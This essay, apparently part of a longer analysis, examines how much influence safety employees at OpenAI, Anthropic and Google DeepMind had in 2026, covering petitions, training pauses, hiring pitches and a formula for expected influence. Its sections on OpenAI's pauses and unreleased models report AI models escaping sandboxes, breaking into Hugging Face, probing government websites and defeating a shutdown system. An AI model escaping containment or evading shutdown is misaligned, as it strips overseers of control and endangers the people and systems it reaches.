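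John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An executive who privately favours slowing down may assume that competitors would never agree. A public list of those competitors' senior scientists makes that harder to believe. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which went further than the statement.

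Two months later Amodei used the petition's phrase for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. He did not mention being persuaded by his staff. Instead, he attributed his change of mind to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face and to AI advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Executives may not always notice or admit where they got an idea, but Amodei had already signed the petition in July, so it may have expressed his views more than it changed them.

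The US government gave the signatories only part of what they wanted. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). None of this coverage attributes the agreement to the petition.

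The petition's clearest effect was on the terms of the debate. By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was describing his policy as "pacing", the word that Jasmine Wang had coined as an employee at OpenAI. No company had yet agreed to a limit because of her idea.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in the summer and autumn. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

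The company announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that, in its incident report, OpenAI linked the pause to a separate failure on 20 September. An internal research model had found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and had escaped a restricted training environment. The system for shutting it down also failed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

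Both pauses came soon after a failure that would have alarmed almost any management. Condon also mentions pressure from lawmakers and technical experts, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. These causes seem enough to explain the pauses, even without any campaign by employees.

A few reports do suggest that staff may have played a part. Nolan's September article on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggested that companies had paused some training partly because of employees' concerns. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covers a staff meeting that month at which Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui lists resignations, former researchers' viral warnings and the security disclosures among the events before the meeting, but their order doesn't show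 that one caused another. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run would have freed some capacity, though nobody has shown that this affected the decision.

Staff almost certainly mattered in a less dramatic way. Someone had to notice that a model had escaped, work out how, and tell an executive how bad it was. A company without such staff might not have known it had a reason to stop. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni did some of this work after the Hugging Face break-in. This direct work is valuable even if another competent investigator would have reached the same conclusion.

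### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

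Moving that many people is a large commitment, and close to what worried employees had been asking for. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026), Amodei said the delay was not a response to a specific incident, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Neither Nolan nor Ortutay credits employees.

Staff influence is more plausible here than in OpenAI's pauses because no incident triggered the delay. Evan Hubinger had already said publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Shaya Zarkesh's letter came out four days before the announcement, but it can't have caused the delay, which Zarkesh already knew about and counted among the company's recent sacrifices.

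But Anthropic had also come under a lot of outside pressure. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who had helped to make it what it was. There were also rumours that its models had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those findings would be a good reason to guard a model's weights more closely, whatever the company's employees thought.

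Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that waiting six weeks would seriously harm a newly listed company. If a short delay does little commercial harm, safety staff should find it fairly easy to argue for one, but much harder to win a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake.

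Amodei suggested that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's most important safety decision of 2026 was to remove from its safety policy, in February, a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

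In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo and others hoped that governments would turn voluntary commitments of this kind into law. The United States had not done so when Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and it has no federal law that regulates AI models.

The change probably weakened safety staff's influence at Anthropic. Neel Nanda had found that Google DeepMind's written rules made his colleagues more interested in safeguards once a model approached a threshold. Similarly, an Anthropic researcher who thought a model's risks were out of control could once have held the company to its promise to stop. After February, the researcher would have to persuade Anthropic's leaders that stopping was worth losing their position, when they had just given that loss as their reason for not promising to stop.

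It isn't clear how many employees objected. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic at the time but criticised the change publicly only after leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned that same month, didn't mention the pledge. Some safety staff may have supported removing it, because Anthropic gave a safety argument for doing so. Holden Karnofsky, for example, had been working on revisions to the policy in 2025. Employees and executives could therefore have agreed about the danger and still disagreed about whether stopping alone would reduce it.

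Amodei has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Employees and evaluators can at least test a written condition, but nobody outside the company can check what its leaders believe. He also called for laws to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This is roughly the rule that Anthropic had dropped for itself, applied to every company at once, and it is consistent with the reason the company gave in February.

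### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

In late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. The sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models.

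Employees who knew what a release could lead to told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several at frontier companies felt their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The companies had not resolved these questions, so Mills's report is evidence of what staff think but not of what they can change. It does suggest that *D*, the chance that an important decision is still open, was unusually high, because staff were discussing whether to release the next models at all. In most years they could hope at best to add a test before a launch.

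But employees could persuade a company not to release a model and still not get what they wanted. One option under discussion was to keep the best models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. A company could also still use such a model to build a stronger one, the process that the 1,171 petitioners wanted to pace. For someone worried about losing control of AI, decisions about training and internal use are at least as important as the launch, and fewer outsiders can see them.

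### Which employees have leverage

Employees have almost no formal power over these decisions. The law professor Ann Lipton, quoted by Tangermann, said that at Anthropic the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are together "the ones who actually have governance power". A former employee doubted that even the trust had meaningful power. To change a decision, staff have to rely on persuasion or on the company's need for them.

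Curi's explanation is that the best machine-learning researchers are extremely scarce. In 2025 some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They can mostly say what they like on X, even about their employer's strategy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. This is Hirschman's point about voice and exit, that executives listen to people whose departure would seriously hurt the company.

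Those researchers were also acting together and in public. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 the same way, although they were not campaigning for safety then. An executive can ignore one critic much more easily than several hundred, and a public letter shows everyone how many there are.

A new safety hire usually has neither advantage. Many strong candidates want these jobs, and a company can lose a junior evaluator without delaying a product. The recruit can sign a petition, but one more signature changes little. Even on the generous assumption that *Pacing the Frontier* raised the chance of a useful international agreement by ten percentage points, an equal share for each of the 1,171 signatories would be less than 0.01 points. A first-year researcher's signature surely counted for less than Amodei's.

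The recruit might do better by giving influential colleagues evidence to use. Nanda described most of Google DeepMind's safety staff as supporting a few senior people with research and evidence. A test result that convinces a leading capabilities researcher could have more effect than anything the recruit says directly to an executive. Wang's idea spread through colleagues who adopted it. But OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni, which suggests that a safety researcher's contacts don't offer the same protection as scarcity. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits, though OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out.

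Someone in a senior capabilities role may have far more leverage, but it comes from the same work that speeds up AI. In the formula for expected influence, a researcher whom the company can't replace has a high *H* and perhaps a high *C*, but also a high *A*, the harm from advancing capabilities. A person already in such a job can use the leverage while doing little extra harm, especially if they would otherwise stay and say nothing. Someone who takes such a job now would start doing harm on the first day but would gain the leverage only if they became one of the few researchers whom executives fear losing, which most never will.

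Job candidates may have some leverage too. Amodei writes that when people accept an offer because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He doesn't name an example, and the story makes Anthropic look good, but it is plausible because the leverage comes from the same scarcity. Candidates influence the company they turn down rather than the one they join, and they can do so only if several companies want to hire them.

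This scarcity of researchers may not last. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If models do more of the research, companies will need fewer human researchers and be less affected by their resignations. The employees with the most influence in 2026 could then lose it just as companies face the decisions about self-improving AI that most worry those employees.

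## How hiring pitches can overstate a recruit's influence

The employees who seem to have influenced frontier companies in 2026 were mostly researchers with scarce skills who acted together. A new safety hire is rarely in that position, but candidates can't always tell this from what employers, staff and advisers say. Even an accurate account of a job can leave a candidate expecting to change more than they will be able to.

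### What candidates heard, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team was also a job advert. It told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch" and that "you could make enormous contributions". The pitch was about research rather than influence, but OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and a reader could reasonably conclude that executives would back the team.

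Anthropic made bigger claims about influence in 2024. In the job advert *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, it wrote that the new team would help the company's leaders settle on an approach that would "raise the safety waterline in industry". By October it was also advertising for someone to lead the team. *Head of Responsible Scaling* offered that person a "crucial role in shaping the future of AI safety".

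OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity, got the most attention. OpenAI's advert, *Head of Preparedness*, sought someone to "own OpenAI's preparedness strategy end-to-end", from testing models for dangerous abilities to coordinating the protections against them. "This will be a stressful job," Sam Altman wrote on X, according to Fortune (2025), adding that the new hire would face difficult work almost immediately. Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’* identified one likely source of stress: the month before, Altman had strongly implied that he would raise OpenAI's annual revenue from about $13 billion to $100 billion in less than two years.

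Staff write pitches too. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) told candidates for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team that "first and foremost, you will be doing very impactful work". They said the team had significant support from the company's leaders, and that any member who raised an objection within the team would get a hearing. In the formula for expected influence, the promise of a hearing covers *H*, the chance of being heard, but only by teammates, and does not cover *C*, the effect on an executive's decision.

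In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe. He may well be right, since the companies train the models. But he was talking about the direct work of several whole teams, and a listener considering a job could easily mistake this for a claim about one person's influence.

### How a claim grows

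The Superalignment promise shows how quickly people can start treating promised resources as delivered ones. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, and the team never got close to that. The summary at the top of OpenAI's post didn't mention that the computing power would be spread over that period. Two days later, Crouse (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* that the team would use 20% of OpenAI's "total compute power". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Both overstatements came from outsiders who weren't recruiting for the team.

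Company documents also show that a job title can suggest more authority than the job carries. Companies often use "own" to mean being responsible for getting something done. In its advert for a head of preparedness, OpenAI said the recruit would "own" its strategy, but asked only that test results "directly inform launch decisions". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes those decisions. Anthropic expected its head of responsible scaling to make "key recommendations to leadership", though that person could also make some decisions about how to carry out its safety policy. In a later advert, from 2026, Anthropic wanted someone to "own" the list of commitments in the policy, take new versions to the board for approval, and involve the policy's owners "when a decision is needed".

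Authority can also change after someone is hired. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the preparedness job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. At the end of July, the *Financial Times* cited sources saying that the company was breaking up his team, which OpenAI denies. According to a summary of the newspaper's report by Fame Systems, a German IT firm, Scandinaro would now concentrate on the safety of AI that improves itself.

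The "end-to-end" job that OpenAI advertised seems to have lasted about six months. CTech reports that OpenAI says dividing the work among existing teams builds safety more deeply into development. The company may be right, and self-improving AI may be the most important of the subjects involved.

Pitches that credit each member with the whole team's work are harder to document. The clearest example is another 2026 advert, in which Anthropic told applicants for its Product Public Policy team, "You own the policy dimensions of every major model release." The successful applicant would be "a member" of that team, so colleagues presumably share the work. Farquhar and Shah were more careful, listing achievements such as the first suite of tests for dangerous capabilities and writing "we" throughout. A candidate could plausibly still confuse what the team did with what they would do themselves,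 but nobody has shown how often this happens.

Employers use the word "alignment" for several different kinds of work. OpenAI's *AI Alignment*, an undated advert for a research engineer, listed training models on human feedback as the first of three main approaches. 80,000 Hours notes that this method has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the whole field. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* to study how AI and society affect each other. OpenAI's mission alignment team, which had seven members according to Platformer, promoted the company's mission.

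All of these are legitimate uses of the word, but someone who wants to stop AI from escaping human control could accept any of the three jobs by mistake. The 2024 dispute over one of OpenAI's role descriptions was partly about the same ambiguity.

A pitch will usually include successes and leave out failures, though this is only partly documented. The three examples that 80,000 Hours gives on its 2026 page for people at frontier companies are all successes. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements kept some former staff quiet until 2024, and ordinary confidentiality rules probably still cover most of what executives refuse. Some successes are confidential too, such as an extra test that a researcher got added before a launch. Outsiders can't tell whether more successes or failures are hidden, but a recruiter is much more likely to mention the successes.

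80,000 Hours also warns candidates about staff they meet at interview who praise the company's impact. It thinks most of them are honest but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", though it cites no data. Farquhar and Shah document a related kind of selection. They screen applicants for "mission alignment", and wrote that they described their team's unusual approach mainly to attract people who were enthusiastic about it. They were selecting for concern about AGI and agreement with their methods, not for faith in Google, and they said the team disagreed a lot about details and plans. Still, people who join such a team and stay plausibly think better of it than those who declined or left.

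Finally, a company may steer someone who applied for a safety role towards a different one. 80,000 Hours says it has "heard of" companies suggesting this during the application process. This report is second-hand and gives no company names or number of cases, so it is only slightly better than speculation. A recruiter might suggest another role because it suits the candidate, but the candidate would still need to judge that role from scratch, since what they had heard about the influence of safety staff may not apply to it.

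### Who gains from a generous pitch

Recruiters need to fill jobs, and most of the harm falls on the candidate if a job turns out to be less influential than it sounded. A reputation for safety probably helps them recruit. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (May 2024) argued that commitment to safety might become an increasingly important factor in hiring. Her main evidence was that Jan Leike had left OpenAI for an almost identical job at Anthropic, at a time when experienced researchers could reportedly get pay packages worth up to $10 million.

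One prominent hire and a run of resignations don't show how ordinary applicants choose an employer. Dario Amodei says other companies took an interest in Anthropic's practices after losing candidates to it. His account suggests that safety affects applicants' choices, but as Anthropic's CEO he has a motive to tell it. If safety does affect their choices, a company can attract worried applicants by becoming safer or, with less effort, by sounding safer.

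Careers advisers have a different incentive, because they can easily count people who changed their plans or found a job, but can't easily measure whether those people then changed a company's decision. 80,000 Hours publishes the number of people who say it changed their career plans. On its page for people at frontier companies, it also quotes a client whose adviser introduced them to someone at SaferAI, and who had a job there "within a few weeks". SaferAI isn't a frontier company, and although the job may have been an excellent match, the client hadn't necessarily achieved anything in it yet.

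Employees have reasons to believe their own pitch. Someone who has accepted a high salary, and perhaps defended the decision to sceptical friends, will want to think the job is worth doing, and recruiting a friend can feel like confirmation that it is. Shaya Zarkesh's account of motivated reasoning at Anthropic describes this sort of pressure from the inside, although it covers how staff judged the company and its competitors, not how they recruited.

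These incentives are real, but there is little evidence that they change what people tell candidates. Nobody seems to have compared recruiters' claims with what the recruits later achieved. The best available test is whether people with an incentive to exaggerate do so, and the results are mixed. 80,000 Hours has strengthened its warnings about frontier companies since 2023, even though a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic's job adverts range from grand to very restrained.

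Recruiters can also believe a pitch that turns out to be wrong. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, and Leike resigned within a year, complaining that his team had struggled for computing power. He presumably believed what he had told candidates. A candidate who checks only whether the recruiter is sincere could still be badly misled.

### Discounting a claim

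Suppose a company hires ten people for a safety team, and a recruiter tells each of them that they will shape a certain policy. Hiring all ten raises the chance that the company adopts the policy from 50% to 100%.

Together the ten recruits added 50 percentage points to the chance of adoption. That is an average of 5 points each, so each recruit can take credit for 5% of the policy's value. A recruit who thought the policy depended entirely on them would overestimate their influence by a factor of 20, because the policy already had a 50% chance of adoption without the team and the recruit shares credit for the increase with nine colleagues.

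In the formula, *D* (the chance that the decision arises and is still open) and *H* are both 1 here, and the average *C* is 0.05. These are generous assumptions. If the ten instead raised the chance of adoption only to 70%, and the people the company would otherwise have hired would have raised it to 60%, the average *C* would be 0.01. If there were also only an even chance that the policy came up while they worked there, the expected share would fall to 0.5%.

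Even a small share of the policy's benefit can be large. If the policy cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves about 800,000 lives on average, and a 5% share of that is 40,000 lives. A candidate has to discount both this benefit and *A*, the harm from speeding up capabilities.

An anonymous respondent quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person doing capabilities work would add just 1/6,000 to the total, because about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. To the respondent, the benefits of having that person learn the field, and perhaps later lead part of AI safety, seemed much larger. The respondent may be right about the comparison, but divided the harm among thousands of people while giving the individual full credit for the benefits.

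A six-thousandth share can still be a large effect. If all those researchers together raised the risk of human extinction by 6 percentage points, an equal share would be 0.001 points, or 80,000 expected deaths. A researcher at a frontier company also probably speeds up progress more than the average conference author.

### When dividing by heads gives the wrong answer

An equal share, here 5 points each, is a sensible way to split credit or to judge whether hiring all ten was worthwhile. But it can badly mislead one person deciding whether to join, because *C* depends on what the other nine would do without that person. If any nine could have got the policy adopted, each of the ten adds nothing. If the executive would have agreed only when all ten insisted, each adds the full 50 points.

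A petition often has an effect only if enough people sign it. For example, the chief executive of a company with 201 employees might take a petition seriously only if a majority, at least 101 people, sign. Reaching that number might raise the chance of the better decision by 50 percentage points. One employee's signature would then affect that chance only if exactly 100 of the other 200 employees sign.

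The chance of that depends on how close the result is likely to be:

| What the employee expects of the other 200 | Chance that their signature decides it | Expected effect of signing | Equal share per expected signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signs with probability 50%, independently | 5.6% | 2.8 points | 0.25 points |
| Any number from 0 to 200 is equally likely | 0.5% | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
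| Each signs with probability 80%, independently | practically zero | practically zero | 0.31 points |

The last column divides the expected gain from the whole petition by the number of people likely to sign. This equal share estimates the value of one signature well when the employee has no idea how many colleagues will sign. It understates that value by a factor of about eleven in a close contest, and greatly overstates it when the petition is going to succeed easily.

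In a real petition, colleagues influence one another, so an early signature can bring in others, and executives seldom say how many signatures would change their decision. When 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, the first few signatures may have mattered a great deal, but the last few hundred probably made no difference. A recruiter who tells a candidate that "every voice counts" could therefore be right about a close vote but wrong about most other decisions. The candidate should find out whether the decisions they care about depend on anything like a threshold of employee support, and whether the company has recently come close to one.

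### Accurate pitches, and the cost of understatement

Some adverts describe the job fairly. In its advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, from 2025 or early 2026, Anthropic asked for people to contribute "ideas, figures, and writing" to papers and run experiments that would "feed into" efforts such as its safety policy. A new researcher could expect to do this work, and the company made no promise about what its leaders would decide.

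Anthropic's job advert *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, posted on 16 January 2026, was even franker. The successful applicant would help run the company's safety policy for $190,000 to $285,000 a year and would "propose" changes to it. Anthropic wanted someone who would enjoy balancing the reduction of catastrophic risks against "staying on the frontier of AI development", which was fair warning to anyone hoping to slow the company down. The next month, Anthropic removed its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it couldn't control. An applicant still being interviewed then would have been too late to affect the most important decision about the policy that year, however influential the job was afterwards.

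Farquhar and Shah also told candidates about weaknesses. They thought their focus on future systems had probably made the team late to some useful work on present ones. They said they saw their role mainly as producing evidence and techniques rather than advocating, which should put off anyone who wants to spend their time lobbying executives. They also made an appropriately hedged claim about the counterfactual value of their direct work, writing that it was "plausible" that nobody else would have done much of their recent work.

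OpenAI's wording for the head of preparedness role was also fairly accurate if candidates read beyond the word "own". The information was often available, so part of the problem is that candidates remember the exciting phrase.

Understating influence can mislead people just as much. A good evaluator who hears that insiders never change anything might turn down a job where their tests would have delayed a dangerous release. Someone who takes the job anyway may not object when an executive would have listened. Pessimistic advice probably also has the most effect on people who think hardest about whether their work could do harm, which leaves more of the jobs to applicants who worry less. Miles Brundage's teams appear to have changed how OpenAI tested and documented its models, and a candidate in 2018 who had heard only about failures might never have joined those teams.

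### Questions for a candidate to ask

The most useful question for a candidate to ask is probably which decisions changed because of the team. A candidate can examine a specific answer, such as "We asked for two more weeks of testing, and the product team had to move the date," whereas "We have a lot of input into launches" only describes meetings. It also helps to ask what the company had planned before the team objected, because an executive may have been about to delay the launch anyway.

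The best person to confirm a recruiter's claim about the team's influence is someone who had to give something up because of it, such as a product manager whose launch was delayed. Former team members are also useful, especially those who left on ordinary terms and have no equity. If the recruiter can't suggest anyone outside the team, that is a reason to be cautious, though small teams may have few people to offer.

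Candidates should also ask which of the team's requests the company has refused. Any team that asks for difficult things will sometimes be turned down, so an interviewer who can't think of a refusal either works for an unusually accommodating company, doesn't know of the refusals, or belongs to a team that asks only for what it expects to get. Confidentiality may prevent a full answer, but most interviewers can describe the kind of request and who refused it.

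Other questions depend on the job:

- How much computing power did the team request last quarter, and how much did it receive? A promise about next year is much weaker evidence.
- Who makes the final decision if the team and a product leader disagree, and when did that person last side with the team?
- Which important decisions are likely to come up in the next year, and which has the company already made?
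- Who held this job before, and what are they doing now? If the job is new, who did the work?
- Can the company move the recruit to another team without their agreement? A candidate who applied for one role and received an offer for another should ask why.
- What may staff publish, and which outside evaluators may they talk to? After OpenAI's firings in October 2026, it makes sense to get this answer in writing.
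- How many other people would the company credit with the achievement the recruiter just described?

It helps to ask two people at the company the same questions separately and compare their answers. A candidate can then put their own numbers into the formula before accepting the job, and review them after a year.
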